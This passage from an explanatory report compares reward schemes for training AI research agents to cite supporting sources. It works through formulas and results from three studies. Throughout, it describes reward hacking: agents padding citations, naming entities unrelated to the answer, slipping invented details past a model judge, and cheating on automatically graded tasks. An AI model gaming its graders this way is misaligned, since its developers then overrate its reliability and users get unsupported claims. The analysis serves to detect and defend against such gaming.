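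- *q′* − *q* if it had said "not helpful"

A model that drops from 0.9 to 0.2 when its evidence disappears earns 0.7. One that stays at 0.9 earns nothing.

The total reward, for a correctly formatted attempt, is the average of the identifier score, the altered-evidence score and an answer score:

answer score = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

The weight α shrinks as the model gets more answers right, so the total gradually depends less on the support score and more on plain correctness. If α fell to 0.1, support would make up only about 3% of the total. Support would then affect training least when the model is most accurate, which is also when it can most often answer from memory.

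A model can also pass the altered-evidence test without checking any facts, because the replacement text is on an unrelated topic and recognising the subject is enough. The audit by Onweller and colleagues showed that pages on the right topic often fail the fact check. A harder test would change one number in a snippet and check whether the answer changes.

The inserted snippets could also encourage the model to accept any text that looks relevant, including something like the bixonimania preprints. The snippets need not be true, and the model gets a higher reward for finding them helpful.

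Ma and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model and tested it on seven sets of questions. Its accuracy was 4 to 11 percentage points higher than that of an agent with the same tools that was trained only on the format and answer rewards. When they removed the support score, training became unstable and often collapsed.

These results are encouraging, but they measure correct answers, not how many citations supported their claims. The best evidence that the model used its sources comes from the test with the blank results, where it reported finding nothing useful and tried another tool.

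### Rewarding supported steps

Zhang and colleagues reward each step towards an answer. Suppose an agent is asked for the birthplace of the architect who designed a city's tallest building. It might guess correctly, or find the birthplace without confirming which building is the tallest. Their method, citation-aware rubric rewards, breaks the question into separate statements: this building is the tallest, this person designed it, and this person was born in this town.

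A statement counts only if it passes three tests. The final response must name the people, places or things in it, the cited pages must fully support it, and a chain of other supported statements must link it to the final answer. The rubric score is:

rubric score = statements that pass all three tests / all statements

The program divides the rubric score by the best score among the attempts at the same question. The total reward for a correct final answer is 0.7 + 0.3 × this adjusted score. A wrong answer gets 0.

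If four of ten statements pass in one attempt and eight pass in the best attempt, the first attempt has an adjusted score of 0.5 and, if its answer is correct, a reward of 0.85. A correct answer with no supported statements still gets 0.7.

The experiments used models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. When the agents could search at length, training with rubric rewards raised their average accuracy across four test sets by 8.0 and 6.0 percentage points, respectively, compared with training only on correct answers.

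More relevant here is a comparison of 30-billion-parameter agents on questions that all of them solved. The questions had 10.1 statements on average.

| Training | Pages cited | Statements supported by the cited pages | Supported and linked to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Then rewarded for correct answers only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Or rewarded for correct answers and rubrics | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

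Rewarding agents only for correct answers made citation support worse, as the example with five citations would suggest. Rubric rewards improved it, but only about half of the statements passed all three tests. The agents were also scored with the same kind of rubric that one of them was trained on, which may favour that agent.

Reward hacking was a practical problem. Without the third test, agents learned to name things that fitted a single statement but were unrelated to the final answer. Zhang and colleagues also counted at most 20 cited pages, because an agent could otherwise cite many pages to raise the chance that some would support each statement.

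The judge reads all the cited pages together, so an agent can still pass with a citation attached to the wrong claim. If a response cited both the vaccine trial and the eye study from Jeong's example but attached each to the wrong sentence, both sentences could pass. Search extracts count as page content, so the agent can get credit for citing a page without opening it. The rubrics also cover only what was asked, so a false remark about something else isn't penalized.

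Giving more weight to support can make a model's answers less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues raised support's share of the reward from 30% to 50%, the smaller model gave fewer correct answers on all four test sets. Rewarding support in wrong answers as well made the model do much worse.

### Rewarding each supported citation

The third method also checks each citation against its own claim. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, start by collecting documents on a topic and dividing it into smaller questions that the documents can answer. From these, language models write a research task and about seven criteria for judging a report on it. The total reward is:

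reward = 0.5 × criteria + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

To score citations, a model judge assesses each claim in two ways. Recall is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly supports it and 0 if it doesn't. Precision is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if not. A claim that needs a citation but has none gets a recall of 0. The two combine into one score per claim:

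claim score = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

If both are 0, the claim scores 0. The average claim score makes up 60% of the citation reward. The other 40% depends on surface features: whether the identifiers are valid, whether the cited passages are long enough to be meaningful, how evenly the citations are spread, and whether there are at least six different ones.

Multiplying the weights shows how little depends on whether the cited text supports the claim:

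| What earns the reward | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Cited text supports the claims and is relevant | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% |
| Valid, well-spread and numerous citations | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% |
| Any citation at all (part of the format reward) | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |

The two surface rewards add up to 12%, the same as the reward for support. A model that adds six real but irrelevant citations to a report with none can gain the full 12% if they are well spread and attached to claims that need a source. Their irrelevance doesn't lower the score, because those claims already scored 0 without citations.

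The criteria, which make up half of the total, reduce this risk indirectly. Many of them require the report to contain a particular fact from the collected documents, so a model usually has to find the right information. But the model can still earn those points if it cites the wrong page for that fact.

Zhu and colleagues still got good results when they trained an eight-billion-parameter model and measured its citations on a separate test about scientific literature.

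| Stage of training | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with search | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| After imitating 200 example reports | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| After 75 steps of reinforcement learning | 89.3% | 72.1% |
| After 140 steps | 91.5% | 72.2% |

Imitating good examples accounted for most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning then added about 8 points of precision and 11 of recall, but recall stopped improving after 75 steps. The citation reward was only one part of the training, so it is unclear from the table how much of the gain the reward caused.

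Zhu and colleagues also tested the criteria by changing three to five facts in each of 750 reports. The criteria didn't score the original higher than the altered version in 46 cases (6.13%), compared with 99 (13.20%) for criteria that a model wrote after an ordinary search. A single wrong fact would be harder to detect, because the seven or so criteria can't cover everything in a long report. The test changed facts but not citations, so the criteria could miss a misattributed source.

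### Training against the judge

All three methods rely on a model judge to assess support, so they also reward answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Sometimes the judge's instructions cause these errors. In DeepRubric, a claim counts as "fully supported" if the source supports most of the information in it. A sentence with four correct details and one invented number could therefore get full marks, and a model could get a doubtful detail accepted by including it among well-supported ones.

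Training can also lower the share of unsupported citations that the judge catches to below what researchers measured in testing. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 citations are unsupported, with 50 citing a source on the wrong subject and 50 overstating the source. The judge catches 90% of the first kind (45) and 40% of the second (20), or 65% overall. If training cuts the first kind to 10 but leaves the second at 50, the judge catches 9 + 20 = 29 of the remaining 60, or 48%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is likely whenever some errors are easier to catch than others.

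In this example, the number of flagged citations falls by 55%, but the number of unsupported ones falls by only 40%, so anyone who measured progress with the training judge would overestimate the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human verdicts on 95.1% of 164 statements. But those statements came from only ten attempts by a model that had not yet trained against the judge. The judge could be less accurate on the finished model's answers.

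AI agents can also pass automatically graded tasks without doing the work. In a typical task, an agent fixes or builds something on a computer, and a program tests the result. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) audited 1,968 such tasks and found that leading models could cheat on 16% of them. In its remedy, one AI system attacks the grading program and another repairs it. On the Terminal Bench tasks, this cut the success rate of known attacks from 50% to 39%, and of attacks made without hints from 39% to 17%. Agents still solved the tasks as well as before.

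Before training with a citation judge, developers could test it by having a model write plausible claims and cite real papers on the same subject that do not contain them. Developers could then use each claim the judge wrongly accepted to find faults in its instructions or its reading of the source.

The repaired grading programs still let some attacks through, and a repaired judge probably would too. Developers should therefore have people check, before and after training, whether a random sample of the model's citations support its claims. If the judge's score rises but the share of citations that pass this check does not, the model has learned to satisfy the judge.
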